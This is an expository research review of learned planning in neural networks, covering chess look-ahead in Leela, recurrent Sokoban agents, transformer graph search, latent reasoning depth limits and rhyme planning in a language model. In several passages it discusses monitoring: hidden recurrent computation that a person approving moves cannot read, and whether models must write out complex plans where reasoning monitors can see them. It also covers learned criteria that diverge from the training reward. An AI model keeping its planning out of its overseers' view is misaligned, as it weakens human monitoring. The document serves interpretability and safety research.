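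To test this explanation, they used *steering*, which shifts a network's activations in a chosen direction while it runs. Steering along a direction they found at layer 13 made the network less sensitive to the opponent's threats. On a general set of 10,000 puzzles, the steered network solved 519 that the original had failed and failed 129 that the original had solved, raising the success rate from 88.6% to 92.4%. It also solved 71.7% of the 8,648 forgotten puzzles.

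That last figure probably overstates how often look-ahead had found the answer. Steering also solved 34.4% of the general puzzles that no layer had solved, where there was no earlier answer to restore. The earlier layers may also have found some of the forgotten solutions by luck, since they tend to favor aggressive moves, and more than three-quarters of those solutions are checks and a similar share are captures. A narrower test, which gives a more cautious estimate, used forgotten puzzles where patching showed look-ahead and layer 13 still ranked the right move first. Cutting the one connection in the layer-12 head removed that move from first place in 29.9% of them. The rest may depend on other connections, or on heuristics that happen to favor the same move.

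BT4 makes a similar mistake even when no long calculation is needed. *Tracing the Thought of a Grandmaster-level Chess-Playing Transformer* describes a position where White's queen can give checkmate in one move. BT4 assigns that move a probability of 28.8%, compared with 35.8% for a pawn capture. Removing a white pawn on g2 that has nothing to do with the checkmate raises the queen move to 91.7%. Ablating just the feature that detects this pawn raises it to 90.6%. The researchers trace the mistake to features related to defense, which biased the network too strongly against attacking.

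In a forgotten puzzle, the look-ahead mechanism can be at work and still not predict the network's move. Someone who saw only the move might conclude that the network couldn't see two moves ahead, and would often be wrong. Safety evaluations that judge a system's planning by its answers could make the same mistake. Sandmann's team found that steering can recover forgotten puzzles, and that Leela's ordinary tree search also recovers them if it has enough time.

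### Multi-move patterns

Pattern matching could also explain most of the look-ahead results. The network could have learned a pattern such as "sacrifice the knight on g6 if the pawn has to take it and a rook can reach h4". To check whether the pattern applies, it would have to examine h4 and the rook's path. Patching h4 would then spoil the answer, and a probe could identify h4 as the next landing square. Cruz accepts that the experiments can't distinguish true planning from sophisticated pattern matching.

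Such a pattern still counts as look-ahead, so the disagreement is about how general the ability is. A network that follows moves step by step should handle an unfamiliar combination if it has enough layers, while one that relies on multi-move patterns needs something similar in its training data. The connections work at several distances, which supports the first explanation, but their dependence on exchanges and checkmates supports the second. Cruz suggests repeating the experiments on positions absent from the training data, or under slightly different rules, which would be a more direct test than more ordinary puzzles.

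Look-ahead is also unusually easy to find in chess because the rules are fixed, the best sequence of moves is usually known, and this network stores information about a move on the squares involved. Jenner told Filan that the findings were unusually clean because chess is such a simple domain, and that planning inside a language model might look quite different.

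## Learned planning in recurrent networks that play Sokoban

Leela's chess networks learn to imitate a search, so it isn't very surprising that they contain some look-ahead. Networks that play the puzzle game Sokoban learned from rewards alone, without a search to imitate, yet researchers have found plans inside them that are easier to interpret than anything found in the chess networks.

In Sokoban, a player moves through a small warehouse and pushes boxes onto target squares. The player can push only one box at a time and can never pull. A box in a corner therefore stays there, and unless that corner is a target, the level is lost. The player may also make a mistake that only becomes apparent later, such as pushing the first box onto the nearest target, where it blocks the way for another box twenty moves later. There is no opponent, so a plan is a sequence of moves, but the player has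 to get much of it right before touching the first box. Sokoban in general is PSPACE-complete, but that implies little about the levels these networks play, which have four boxes on an 8×8 board.

### A network that runs three times before each move

In *An Investigation of Model-Free Planning*, Guez, Mirza and colleagues (2019) asked whether ordinary reinforcement learning could produce planning in a fairly general network. The network played 900,000 training levels. It received 10 points for finishing a level, 1 for pushing a box onto a target and −1 for pushing one off, with a small penalty for every step. The researchers gave it no model of the game, no search program and no examples of good play.

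Their design, the Deep Repeated ConvLSTM (DRC), is a recurrent network whose internal state is laid out like the board. Its best-known version has three layers, each of which stores 32 numbers for every position on the grid and updates them using the neighboring positions. The three layers run three times before each move. If $x_t$ is the encoded board at move $t$ and $f$ is one run through the layers, the new state is

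$$s_t=f(f(f(s_{t-1},x_t),x_t),x_t).$$

The network's state carries over from each move to the next, so the chain of computation grows from nine layers before the first move to 270 by the thirtieth.

After a billion steps of play, the DRC solved 99% of new levels, compared with 96% for the best feedforward network and 84% (90% in its original tests) for a design that explicitly simulated future moves with a learned model of the game. The DRC trained only on levels with four boxes, but its success rate fell by just 3.5% on levels with seven.

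Guez and colleagues also made the player stand still for up to 10 steps at the start of a level, so the network could keep computing on an unchanged board. They tested five networks on the same 5,000 medium-difficulty levels, and success rose by about 5%. A network that only looked up stored answers would gain nothing from waiting. But the score alone can't show what the network does with the extra steps.

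### Plans laid out as arrows

Bush, Chung and colleagues (2025), in *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, looked inside a DRC that solved 97.3% of unseen levels. They thought it might store its plan as a map. They trained probes to predict, for each square, the direction, if any, in which the player would next push a box off it. Other probes predicted the direction from which the player would next step onto the square. Each probe used only the 32 numbers for that square in one layer.

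The probes were trained on 3,000 games and tested on 1,000. In the second layer, the box probe found between 91% and 93% of the future pushes in each direction, and a similar share of its predictions were right. A probe given the raw board instead, including the eight surrounding squares, found only about a third. Probes that predicted the player's move a fixed number of steps ahead did much worse. The network apparently stores where things will move rather than a numbered list of moves.

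The probes' predictions, when drawn on the board, form arrows that usually connect boxes to targets. The arrows grow forward from the boxes and backward from the targets, often on several routes at once. In one example from Bush and colleagues, the network first marks a short, blocked route and then replaces it with a longer one. In another, it reassigns a box to a different target. They chose these examples by hand, but also measured the arrows in 1,000 games where the player had to wait five steps before moving. The arrows predicted what the player later did more accurately as the network computed for longer.

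Bush and colleagues also tested whether they could change the network's plan by editing its activations, a kind of test missing from the chess work. They built 25 levels with a short and a long route for the player and 25 with a short and a long route for a box, then rotated and reflected each level to make eight versions, giving 200 levels of each type. They added the probe's direction for "never" to the squares on the short route, and its direction for the desired move to the start of the long route. The intervention succeeded if the network solved the level by the long route.

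| Layer changed | Player's route | Player's route, random directions | Box's route | Box's route, random directions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 94.6% | 33.7% | 56.2% | 31.5% |
| 2 | 90.1% | 29.8% | 72.7% | 30.9% |
| 3 | 98.8% | 27.8% | 80.6% | 4.1% |

On these simple levels, the probes' directions clearly did better than the random directions, which gave very uneven results. Taufeeque, Quirke and colleagues (2024) ran a similar test on hard levels, described in *Planning in a recurrent neural network that plays Sokoban*. Rewriting a box's planned direction had the intended effect in 49.3% of 24,000 cases. The failures often involved pushes that would have trapped the box. When the researchers tried all three alternative directions and counted a success if any of them worked, the rate rose to 82.5%.

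Their probe also predicted over 90% of box pushes 50 steps in advance. This isn't really comparable to the seven moves found in chess, because a Sokoban step covers only one square and no opponent responds to it.

### Pacing to gain time

Taufeeque and colleagues confirmed the benefit of waiting, finding that six extra steps at the start raised the success rate on medium levels by 4.7%. Waiting longer than 16 steps slightly reduced the gain. On levels that the network solved only with the extra steps, it pushed the first box onto a target about four steps too early without them.

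The network had no action for standing still, only moves in four directions. Instead, the player sometimes walked in a small circle and returned to its starting square without touching a box. These cycles remained after training even though each wasted step carried a 0.1-point penalty. Taufeeque and colleagues collected 13,702 of them, most of which began in the first five steps of a level.

Several results suggest that pacing in cycles persists because it gives the network time to improve its plan. Forcing the player to wait six steps removed about 75% of the early cycles. When the researchers replaced a cycle with the same number of waiting steps, the player followed the path it had originally taken after the cycle for at least 30 steps in at least 60% of levels. They also measured the plan's F1 score, which combines the share of future pushes that a probe finds with the share of its predictions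 that are right. On hard levels, the score was 51% at the start of a cycle, compared with 68% at the same point in other games. It then rose by 0.96 points per step during cycles, compared with 0.60 outside them.

Taufeeque and colleagues also trained new networks that were penalized less for standing still than for moving. As the penalty for waiting shrank, waiting replaced many of the pacing steps, while the total time spent on both stayed roughly constant. They call the pacing deliberate, which may be too strong. A probe for whether the player was in a cycle did only a little better than guessing, so the network may not represent that it is pacing. Training could have produced the pacing just by rewarding harmless moves while the plan was poor.

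### How a path grows and retreats

*Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels* (Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues, 2025), a later paper by an overlapping team, explains much of how the arrows form. The network's state consists of 96 *channels*, each a grid of numbers that matches the board. The researchers inspected all of them and found that 59 hold parts of the plan. In a "push right" channel, for example, a high number on a square means that a box there will go right. Some channels cover roughly the next 10 steps and others cover steps 10 to 50, so the network can store plans for two boxes to use the same square at different times.

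Erasing what these 59 plan channels had stored from earlier steps cut the solve rate by 57.6%, compared with 10.5% for the other 37 channels. Erasing a random 37 of the plan channels still cut it by 41.3%, so the difference isn't due only to the number of channels erased.

The weights that connect the channels form *kernels*, small grids that the network applies in the same way at every square. One group of kernels starts a path next to a box or target. Another extends the path by one square in the same direction, and weaker kernels make it turn corners. When a path runs into a wall, the number there becomes negative. The extension kernels then carry the negative value back along the path, erasing the path until a different route can replace it, which is a form of backtracking. Taufeeque and colleagues tested this on 512 levels by making the negative values positive wherever a path was about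 to shrink. This stopped the shrinking in 85.1% of cases in the long-range channels and 48.9% in the short-range ones.

If a box has two possible routes, the channels for the two directions suppress each other on the box's square, and the stronger one determines the route. Four more networks, trained from different random starting weights, developed similar channels and extension kernels, and most also had this mutual suppression.

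Growing a path one square at a time takes many sequential steps. A straight push of 16 squares needs 16 arrows, so if the first round marks both ends and each later round adds one arrow at each end, the path takes eight rounds to complete. The doubling method from complexity theory would take four. For a push of 64 squares, the first method would take 32 rounds and doubling would take six. Training therefore produced a method whose reach grows in proportion to depth, although a much faster one exists in principle.

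In 2024, Taufeeque and colleagues concluded, with low confidence, that the DRC doesn't search. They found no sign that it stored a value for each plan, and the waiting time a level needed didn't match the effort a standard search program spent on it. The later paper instead presents the network as a mesa-optimizer, in Hubinger and colleagues' sense. The network generates competing routes for a box, and the strength of each route's activation works somewhat like a score.

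That score is unusual, however, because the activations don't measure a path's length, even though training penalized every step. The network usually picks short routes only because they connect first. In one experiment, the researchers started it with two partly built routes, each two squares from completion, and it chose the 13-square route over the seven-square one. This is a harmless case of a learned criterion that differs from the reward. It is debatable whether picking the first path to connect counts as using an explicit criterion, and the researchers can't yet explain how the network decides when to switch from one box to another. The evidence for search is therefore good for a single box's route but much weaker for a whole solution.

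### The loop inside the network

The iteration in a DRC happens in its recurrence, which is itself a loop, so there is no outside planning program to remove. A tool that showed each move to a person and waited for approval would leave that loop in place, provided the network kept its state. If the network ran a few more passes while it waited, it would get extra planning time. Unlike a chain of thought, this loop produces nothing readable except the moves, so the 270 layers of computation before the thirtieth move are otherwise opaque. Looped transformers bring a similar recurrence to language models.

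Feedforward networks are the better test of what one pass can do. While preparing harder levels, Guez and colleagues trained a small DRC with one recurrent layer, ran it once per move and erased its state after every move. It solved about 95% of the standard levels, so most of them need little computation before each move. The medium levels are those that this network failed ten times. Taufeeque and colleagues trained a DRC and a feedforward network for two billion steps each, and found that carrying a plan forward seems to matter more on the medium levels.

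| Network | Weights | Standard levels solved | Medium levels solved |
|---|---|---|---|
| DRC | 1.29 million | 99.3% | 76.6% |
| Feedforward | 3.07 million | 97.9% | 59.4% |

The feedforward network has 27 convolutional layers, so it has enough depth for a single move. But after each move, it has to work out its plan again from the new board. Part of the gap may also reflect slower learning, since the gap on medium levels was 29 points after 100 million steps and had shrunk to 17 by the end.

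The feedforward network does contain a plan. A probe that read all its layers predicted about 80% of box pushes 50 steps ahead, and the plan improved through the early and middle layers. Waiting before acting didn't help, because each pass repeated the same calculation. Bush and colleagues found similar signs of planning in a feedforward network with 24 blocks of layers. Its plans for the boxes improved until about the tenth block, and its plans for the player's own movement improved until about the sixteenth. They call these results preliminary. The network had a workable plan by the tenth block in only two of the four levels they illustrate.

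A single pass can therefore hold a long plan, at least in Sokoban, but the evidence for revising plans is much stronger in recurrent networks. Sandmann and colleagues examined chess puzzles where Leela's network found the winning move in an intermediate layer and then dropped it. They report that in 97.0% of these puzzles, the same network rated the position after the winning move above the position after the move it played. One more pass on each of the two positions would therefore usually have corrected the mistake.

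### A plan that needs a map

The DRC's planning depends heavily on Sokoban's grid layout. Each square has its own place in the network's state, and a push only affects neighboring squares, so a kernel that covers neighboring squares can represent a move directly. When Guez and colleagues replaced the grid in the network's state with a list of numbers, the network solved only 74% of levels, and a network of this kind gained nothing from extra steps. A language model has no comparable map of the subjects it answers questions about.

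Even in Sokoban, the method fails in odd ways. The DRC can get stuck trying to push two boxes onto the same target. Taufeeque and colleagues adapted it to larger boards. It could follow a simple zigzag corridor on boards up to 15×15 but failed at 16×16, however long it waited. The later paper traces such failures to paths that fade as they get longer. Multiplying some of the recurrent weights by 1.2 let the same network solve zigzags up to 25×25, though larger multipliers could make its plans chaotic.

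There is little evidence from other games. Bush and colleagues trained a DRC on a small version of Pac-Man. They found little sign of a plan for the whole game, but probes could predict which squares the player would visit over the next 16 steps. They didn't test whether changing those predictions would change the player's route.

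## How many search steps transformers learn in controlled training

It is hard to say how many steps of planning a chess puzzle or a Sokoban level takes, because a network may recognize part of the solution. Artificial graphs avoid this problem because experimenters choose how many links separate the start from the goal and label every node at random, so the network has nothing to recognize. Most of these experiments use plain transformers, without the map of the board that helped the Sokoban networks.

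### The star graph

A *star graph* has a start node in the center and several branches of equal length. This one has three branches of three nodes each:

```
      /-- 2 --- 9 --- 4
   7 ---- 5 --- 1 --- 8
      \-- 3 --- 6 --- 0
```

The model is given the nine links in random order (5–1, 2–9, 7–3, 1–8, 9–4, 7–5, 6–0, 7–2, 3–6), the start (7) and the target (8), but not the picture. It has to name the first node on the way to the target, which is 5.

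A model can't identify the correct first step from the links near the start, because nodes 2, 5 and 3 each have one link to the start and one link outward, and their branches are equally long. The labels change from graph to graph, so memorizing that 5 is correct doesn't help. A model that has only learned to name a neighbor of the start will be right a third of the time with three branches, or a tenth of the time with ten. To do better, it has to work out which neighbor leads to the target. The easiest way is to work backward from the target, node 8, to 1 and then to 5, which is next to the start.

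The *depth* of a star graph is the number of nodes on each branch, which is three here. A depth of two would be too easy because the answer would be the target's only neighbor.

Working backward through a star graph involves no choices, because only one link leads from each node toward the start. A model that solves star graphs can therefore carry out a chain of dependent steps, but it may not have compared alternatives, as a search does.

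### Why training on whole paths fails

Bachmann and Nagarajan (2024), in *The Pitfalls of Next-Token Prediction*, used star graphs to show that ordinary language model training can fail on a very simple planning task. They trained models, including a small transformer, the pretrained GPT-2 Large and a recurrent model called Mamba, to write the whole path, such as 7, 5, 1, 8. Even after fitting up to 200,000 training graphs perfectly, the models did no better on new graphs of the same shape than picking a branch at random.

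Bachmann and Nagarajan traced the failure to a shortcut. During training, a language model predicts each token from the correct earlier tokens. Given that the path begins 7, 5, it can find the 1 by looking up the other link from 5, without looking ahead. This works for every node except the first one after the start. To check that the models had learned the shortcut, Bachmann and Nagarajan began the answer with a random neighbor of the start node. The models nearly always followed that branch to its end, whether or not it led to the target.

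That leaves only the first node to teach the model to look ahead, and its signal is all or nothing. If any step of the backward chain is wrong, the answer is no better than a guess, so training doesn't reward a method that is partly right. Suppose the model could use any of $c$ operations at each of $l$ steps. A learner that gets credit only for a complete method may have to try

$$c^{\,l}$$

combinations. With ten operations, that makes 1,000 combinations for three steps and 100,000 for five. *The Belief State Transformer* (2024) argues that, once a model has perfected the shortcut, finding the right path is at least as hard as learning *parity*. Parity is the question of whether a string of bits contains an odd number of 1s, and changing any single bit changes the answer.

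The results of two changes to the training support this explanation. When the models wrote the path in reverse, from the target to the start, they could find each node with one look-up, and even models trained from scratch learned the task. Bachmann and Nagarajan also hid the earlier nodes of the answer during training, which disabled the shortcut. Some models then learned to solve the easier graphs, learning the nodes nearest the target first.

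*Language Models, Graph Searching, and Supervision Adulteration* (Frydenlund, 2025) found several other small changes that make the task learnable. They include hiding only some of the earlier nodes, mixing branches of different lengths, and sometimes naming a node partway along the branch as the target. Frydenlund argues that these changes all work by giving the model shorter versions of the same problem. Another change is to train the model to rank upcoming nodes. A similar method in *Predicting the Order of Upcoming Tokens Improves Language Modeling* (2025) reached perfect accuracy on a five-branch graph where standard training failed. But none of Frydenlund's methods kept working as the graphs grew.

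### Learning from a mixture of depths

Saparov, Pawar and colleagues (2024), in *Transformers Struggle to Learn to Search*, trained a transformer to search much further ahead by mixing shallow and deep problems. The six-layer model had to name the next node on the way to a goal in graphs with up to 41 nodes, where paths could split and rejoin. Randomly generated graphs rarely required looking more than one or two steps ahead, and a model trained on them did badly on longer problems. The researchers therefore generated equal numbers of graphs for each distance from 1 to 20 steps, and designed them so that simple heuristics wouldn't work. After 883 million of these examples, the model solved nearly all new problems at every distance up to 20.

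Six layers can't cover 20 links at one link per layer, so the model must use a faster method. To identify it, Saparov and colleagues changed attention weights one at a time and traced which ones affected the answer and what information they carried. In almost all the problems they examined, they found a procedure close to the path doubling that complexity theorists had described. For each node, the model stores a set of other nodes reachable from it, and each layer merges overlapping sets. The model learned this procedure from examples alone. It explores many paths at once, which is much closer to search than tracing one branch of a star graph.

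However, the model often merged smaller sets than the method allows. Another model, trained on problems of up to 12 steps, could also solve problems of 13 and 14 steps but none longer, although six perfect doublings would reach 64 steps. Saparov and colleagues point out that training provided no incentive to merge the largest sets available.

For eight-layer models given a fixed amount of training, the share of runs that learned the task fell almost to zero as the graphs grew. On graphs of up to 31 nodes, larger models didn't reliably need fewer examples. Letting the models write out their steps made the task easier to learn, but they still struggled on larger graphs. Saparov and colleagues concluded that scale alone probably won't produce robust search, though they trained only small models and acknowledged that much larger ones might behave differently. Their main model could also attend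 to its whole input, while language models can attend only to earlier tokens. In Frydenlund's experiments, that restriction accounted for some of the difficulty of star graphs.

The choice of training examples can matter as much as their number. *Transformers Provably Learn Algorithmic Solutions for Graph Connectivity* analyzes a simplified transformer that can handle paths of up to $3^L$ links with $L$ layers. The model learns the correct method from graphs within this limit, but graphs beyond it lead the model to learn a shortcut based on how many links each node has. Restricting the training graphs to the limit led standard transformers to learn the correct method too. Ma and Sojoudi (2026), in *Transformers Provably Learn Graph Search*, proved a similar result for search in which the model writes down each move. With suitable examples, a two-layer transformer learns to follow one branch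 at a time and back up at dead ends, and it can then search new graphs this way.

Transformers don't always learn a method as efficient as doubling. In *Language models can learn implicit multi-hop reasoning*, Yao, Du and colleagues (2025) trained small language models to answer questions that required two, three or four steps of reasoning in a single pass. The number of layers the models needed grew in proportion to the number of steps, and the amount of training data they needed grew exponentially. Training on easier questions first reduced this data requirement but didn't eliminate it.

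### A ceiling of three to seven steps

In *The Depth Ceiling*, Xu, Jettkant and Ruis (2026) investigated the deepest search method that models can discover without training on a mixture of depths. They trained each model on star graphs of a single depth, starting at three, and tested it on new graphs of that depth. If it succeeded, they went back to the original model and trained it on graphs one step deeper. The model had to output only the first node, so Bachmann and Nagarajan's shortcut did not help.

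Because guessing works better when there are fewer branches, Xu and colleagues converted accuracy into a skill score. For $k$ branches,

$$\text{skill}=\frac{\text{accuracy}-1/k}{1-1/k},$$

so guessing scores 0 and perfect play scores 1. An accuracy of 70% gives a skill of 0.4 with two branches and 0.67 with ten. They tested graphs with 2, 3, 4, 5 and 10 branches, and counted a depth as solved if the model was significantly better than chance with at least one of these numbers.

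| Model | Training graphs for each test | Greatest depth solved |
|---|---|---|
| Transformer with 1.6 million weights, trained from scratch | 100,000 | 3 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 10,000 | 3 |
| Qwen2.5-32B | 2,000 | 4 |
| Qwen3-8B | 10,000 | 4 |
| Qwen3-32B | 2,000 | 5 |
| GPT-4o | 100 | 5 |
| GPT-5.4 | None (three worked examples in the prompt) | 7 |

The Qwen models are open language models with 7 to 32 billion weights. GPT-4o learned only two more steps than the tiny transformer, though the larger models did much better with ten branches. The tiny transformer's success at depth three doesn't contradict Bachmann and Nagarajan, who didn't test graphs that shallow.

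Models usually failed abruptly as depth increased. Qwen2.5-7B, for instance, was perfect at depth three but no better than chance at depth four. The small transformer first learned to name a neighbor of the start node. Then it either suddenly learned the whole method or began to memorize its training graphs. Increasing its layers from 8 to 16 or 32 didn't get it to depth four, so a shortage of layers can't explain the failure.

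The exact ceilings are less certain than they look in the table. At depth five, Qwen3-32B was almost perfect with four or five branches but did no better than guessing with two, three or ten. GPT-4o succeeded with every number of branches except four. If the number of steps were the only obstacle, a model that could handle five branches should also have handled fewer. Some of these results probably depended on luck in a particular training run. GPT-4o was also trained on only 100 graphs because fine-tuning it was expensive, although Xu and colleagues found that more data didn't raise the ceiling for the open models.

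Xu and colleagues tested GPT-5.4 differently because OpenAI didn't offer fine-tuning for it. They turned off its written reasoning and put three solved graphs in the prompt. Its average skill fell gradually, from 0.99 at depth four to 0.82 at five and 0.63 at six. It was still better than chance at seven but not at eight. This gradual decline suggests that the model already has a method and makes more mistakes with it as depth increases, rather than failing to find one. Its original training may have included similar problems of many depths, which would make its seven steps hard to compare with the five that GPT-4o learned from graphs of a single depth.

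Xu and colleagues didn't test any later models. Redwood Research's *Estimating No-CoT Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* covers models up to GPT-5.5 on 43 benchmarks, also without written reasoning. But it rates problems by how long people take to solve them, which can't be converted into a number of steps.

### Discovering a method and executing it

When Xu and colleagues trained Qwen3-32B directly on graphs of depth six, it never did better than chance. When they trained it only on graphs of depth five, it beat chance on new graphs up to depth eight. Training can therefore find weights that handle eight steps, but not by using harder problems from the start. Executing a method depends on the number of layers and how efficiently the network uses them. Discovering the method is a separate problem, which depends on whether training rewards progress toward it.

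A mixture of depths helps so much because it leaves the model fewer combinations to consider at once. With ten possible operations per step, a model trained only on 20-step problems faces $10^{20}$ combinations, while one that can already do 19 steps has to find only one more operation out of ten. These numbers exaggerate the difficulty, because gradient descent, the usual training procedure, doesn't try combinations one by one, and every step on a star graph repeats the same look-up. But they explain why Saparov and colleagues' tiny model could learn to search 20 steps ahead while GPT-4o didn't get past five.

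Writing out the steps also avoids the problem of discovery. In another experiment, Xu and colleagues trained models to write the path backward from the target before giving the answer. Each written node takes only one look-up, so the model doesn't have to follow the whole chain in a single pass. All the Qwen models learned this within about 20 training updates and solved graphs of depth 20 almost perfectly. The small transformer usually succeeded too, but failed on some graphs with many branches.

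Execution in a single pass also has limits. When Qwen2.5-7B failed on graphs deeper than those it had trained on, 95% of its wrong answers were nodes on the correct branch. In the example above, that would mean answering 1 instead of 5. The model moved from the target in the right direction but stopped too early.

These limits can be much higher than the ceilings in the table. In *Can Latent Reasoning Drive LLM Outputs Without a Trace?* (Ashuach, Gekhman and colleagues, 2026), small open models trained with labels for the intermediate steps solved star graphs with up to 31 hidden steps, or 32 by Xu and colleagues' count. Xu and colleagues suggest that, if their ceiling holds more generally, models will have to write down any complex plan, which would help people who monitor their reasoning. Their suggestion applies only to plans that models must discover from final answers, since a teacher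 or a well-chosen set of problems can supply the missing steps.

### Removing written steps gradually

A model can also learn with written steps and then give them up. Deng, Choi and Shieber (2024), in *From Explicit CoT to Implicit CoT*, first trained models to write out their working and then removed it from the training examples a few tokens at a time. For 12 × 34, the working consists of the partial products 48 and 360. Early in training, the model has to write both before it answers 408. Later it has to write only the end of the working, and finally just the answer. If $x$ is the question, $z_1,\dots,z_m$ are the tokens of working and $y$ is the answer, training minimizes

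$$-\log P_\theta(y,\,z_{s+1},\dots,z_m\mid x),$$

where $s$, the number of tokens removed, rises from 0 to $m$.

Deng and colleagues used this method to teach multiplication to GPT-2 Small, a model with 117 million weights.

| Digits in each number | Accuracy after training on answers only | Accuracy after gradual removal |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 29% | 100% |
| 5 | 1% | 95% |
| 7 | 0% | 95% |
| 9 | 0% | 99% |

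On seven-digit numbers, removing tokens twice as fast gave worse results, as one would expect if the model needs to master each stage before the next. On 11-digit numbers, GPT-2 Small couldn't manage with no working at all, but it could skip part of the working and still get over 70% right.

This is strong evidence that temporary steps can teach a model something it wouldn't discover from answers alone, but weaker evidence of deep calculation in a single pass. The working for nine-digit numbers takes 246 tokens, but the model doesn't need 246 sequential steps because it can calculate many partial products at the same time. Circuits of fixed depth can also solve multiplication. And GPT-2 Small writes the product one digit at a time, starting with the ones digit, so it has up to 18 passes to finish.

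School math problems are a better test in this respect, because their answers are only about two tokens long. On these, the model Mistral 7B scored 38% after training on answers alone, 51% after gradual removal and 68% when it wrote out its working. Gradual removal therefore led the model to internalize some of the reasoning, but far from all of it.

Xu and colleagues tried gradual removal on star graphs, where the number of steps is known. It raised their small transformer's limit from three steps to six on graphs with two branches, but the limit stayed at three on graphs with three or more. Two-branch graphs are a special case, since a model can follow one branch and choose the other if it doesn't find the target. So gradual removal solved the problem of discovery in the easiest graphs, but the 1.6-million-weight model apparently couldn't carry out the method in graphs with more branches.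 Xu and colleagues didn't report the same experiment on the large language models.

*Transformers Provably Learn to Internalize Chain-of-Thought* (2026) helps explain when removing written reasoning steps succeeds. It studies parity, which is very hard to learn from answers alone. The written steps combine pairs of bits, then pairs of those results, and so on up a tree. Training removes these steps one level of the tree at a time, and the paper proves that a transformer trained this way can learn to give the answer directly. The finished model doesn't have to work through the steps one by one, because it can compute all the steps on the same level at once.

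Other methods set aside space for the hidden steps. *Bridging the Gap Between Latent and Explicit Reasoning with Looped Transformers* (Fan, Svete and Lee, 2026) adds blocks of blank tokens to the input and assigns one block to each written step. It uses a looped transformer, so its results don't show how many steps an ordinary transformer can do in a single pass.

### What a search teacher could add

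Training a model on a search program's answers alone may not deepen its planning. For the example graph, the program would output 5, the same label that Xu and colleagues used in training. A model trained to imitate the program on graphs of a single depth would therefore reach the same limit. The training data would have to include problems of increasing depth or some of the program's intermediate results.

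Training on games may automatically provide problems of increasing depth, since chess games contain mates in one as well as mates in five. In expert iteration, the search also starts from the network's current predictions, so each round trains the network to do only a little more than it already can. This could be how Leela's networks learned to look several moves ahead without training on the lines that the search examined, though none of the chess studies tested this explanation.

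The closest equivalent for language models is distillation from a teacher that writes out its reasoning. In *Implicit Chain of Thought Reasoning via Knowledge Distillation* (2023), a model learns to predict the teacher's internal activations from the question, which lets it skip the written steps. Deng and colleagues report that GPT-2 Small reached 10% accuracy on five-digit multiplication this way, compared with 95% when the written steps were gradually removed during training. However, the teacher follows a fixed procedure and doesn't search among alternatives.

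None of these studies distilled a search program into a large language model and measured how many hidden steps the model could carry out before and after. Researchers could train one copy of a model on the program's choices at a single depth, another on its choices at mixed depths, and a third on its intermediate results as well. Testing all three on deeper graphs than any in training would show whether they had learned a method that works at greater depths. The tests would also need problems that aren't graphs, such as scheduling, because Frydenlund warns that graph search may be hard for reasons that don't apply to other kinds of search.

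## Evidence of planning ahead in language models

Ordinary text, unlike an artificial graph, doesn't have a known number of steps. Researchers studying planning in general-purpose language models therefore look for places where a later word constrains an earlier one. For example, a sentence that will end with "accountant" needs "an" before that word, and a line of verse has to lead up to its rhyme.

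### Predictable words and planned words

Probes can often predict a model's future words from its current activations, but this doesn't prove that the model planned them. In *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale*, Hanna and Ameisen (2026) give the example of a model that outputs 0, 2, 4, 6 and so on. A probe could predict many of the model's future tokens, even though counting by twos requires no planning.

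They therefore set two conditions for latent planning. First, the model must have an internal representation of a later word or idea that causes it to produce that word (*forward planning*). Second, the same representation must cause the model to write earlier words that prepare for that word (*backward planning*). In "The capital of Texas is Austin", the activations at "Texas" may already represent Austin and cause the model to write "Austin" two words later. That meets only the first condition, because the model would have written "is" whatever the capital was.

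One of Hanna and Ameisen's experiments shows that a probe can be misleading. They gave models the first sentence of a children's story and asked for a second sentence that introduced an animal. In Llama-3 8B, a probe on the last token of the prompt predicted which of four animals would appear, with an F1 score of 0.6 to 0.7. They then replaced all the activations on that token with those from a prompt that had led to a different animal. In every model they tested, the story switched to the new animal less than 10% of the time, and in most cases the animal didn't change. The models may have relied on information stored on other tokens, or they may not have selected an animal yet.

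### Information that later passes can use

Each forward pass leaves activations that later passes can use through attention. Wu, Morris and Levine (2024), in *Do Language Models Plan Ahead for Future Tokens?*, give two explanations for why these activations might help predict later tokens. In *pre-caching*, the model computes something because it will help predict a later token, even though it doesn't help predict the next one. In *breadcrumbs*, the model computes only what helps predict the next token, and the same information also turns out to be useful later.

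They separated the two by changing how models train. Let $\ell_j$ be the prediction error at position $j$, and let $\theta_i$ be the weights as the model uses them at position $i$. (The weights are the same everywhere, but the calculation treats each use separately.) Ordinary training follows the slope

$$\sum_i\sum_{j\ge i}\nabla_{\theta_i}\,\ell_j.$$

The terms with $j>i$ train the computation at position $i$ to reduce errors at later positions $j$. *Myopic training* omits these terms, so the model has no incentive to pre-cache, which means computing features at one position only because they help at later ones. The model can still leave breadcrumbs, which are features that help with the current prediction and also turn out to be useful later.

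Wu and colleagues first built an artificial task in which the model sometimes has to add up the sines of the previous ten numbers. A two-layer transformer can do this if it computes each sine when the number arrives, before it is clear whether that sine will be needed. With ordinary training, the model learned this method and its error fell to between 0.003 and 0.1. With myopic training, the error stayed between 0.97 and 1.26, where 1.26 is the error of a model that always answers zero.

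On real text, pre-caching mattered much less. A model with GPT-2's design and 124 million weights reached an error of 3.28 after ordinary training and 3.40 after myopic training, while a version that couldn't see earlier tokens reached 5.33. The myopic model therefore kept about 94% of the benefit of seeing earlier text. Pre-caching became more important as models grew, in tests on models with up to 2.8 billion weights.

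Even pre-caching is weaker than planning in Hanna and Ameisen's sense. A model that stores a sine value for possible later use hasn't changed its current output to reach a goal.

### A rhyme chosen before the line

Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025), in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, found a case that meets both conditions. They gave the line "He saw a carrot and had to grab it" to Claude 3.5 Haiku, a commercial model that Anthropic released in October 2024, and it completed the couplet with "His hunger was like a starving rabbit".

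To see how the model got there, the researchers approximated parts of it with 30 million features, like those found in the chess network BT4, and traced how one feature influenced another. Features for "rabbit" and "habit" were already active at the line break, before the model had written any of the second line. The researchers had expected the model to improvise, picking a rhyme only when it reached the end of the line.

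They then changed these features in the original model. Suppressing "rabbit" made the model write a different line that led up to "habit". Adding a "green" feature from another poem could make the line end in "green", but only if they added it at the line break. The planned word also influenced the words before it, since the "rabbit" features helped produce "like" in the middle of the line by activating features for comparisons.

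In a random sample of 25 poems, the researchers injected "rabbit" or "green" at the line break, and the model ended its line with the injected word 70% of the time. For example, after a first line about the moon's "gentle light", it wrote "Upon the meadow's verdant green", which no longer rhymes but leads naturally to its last word.

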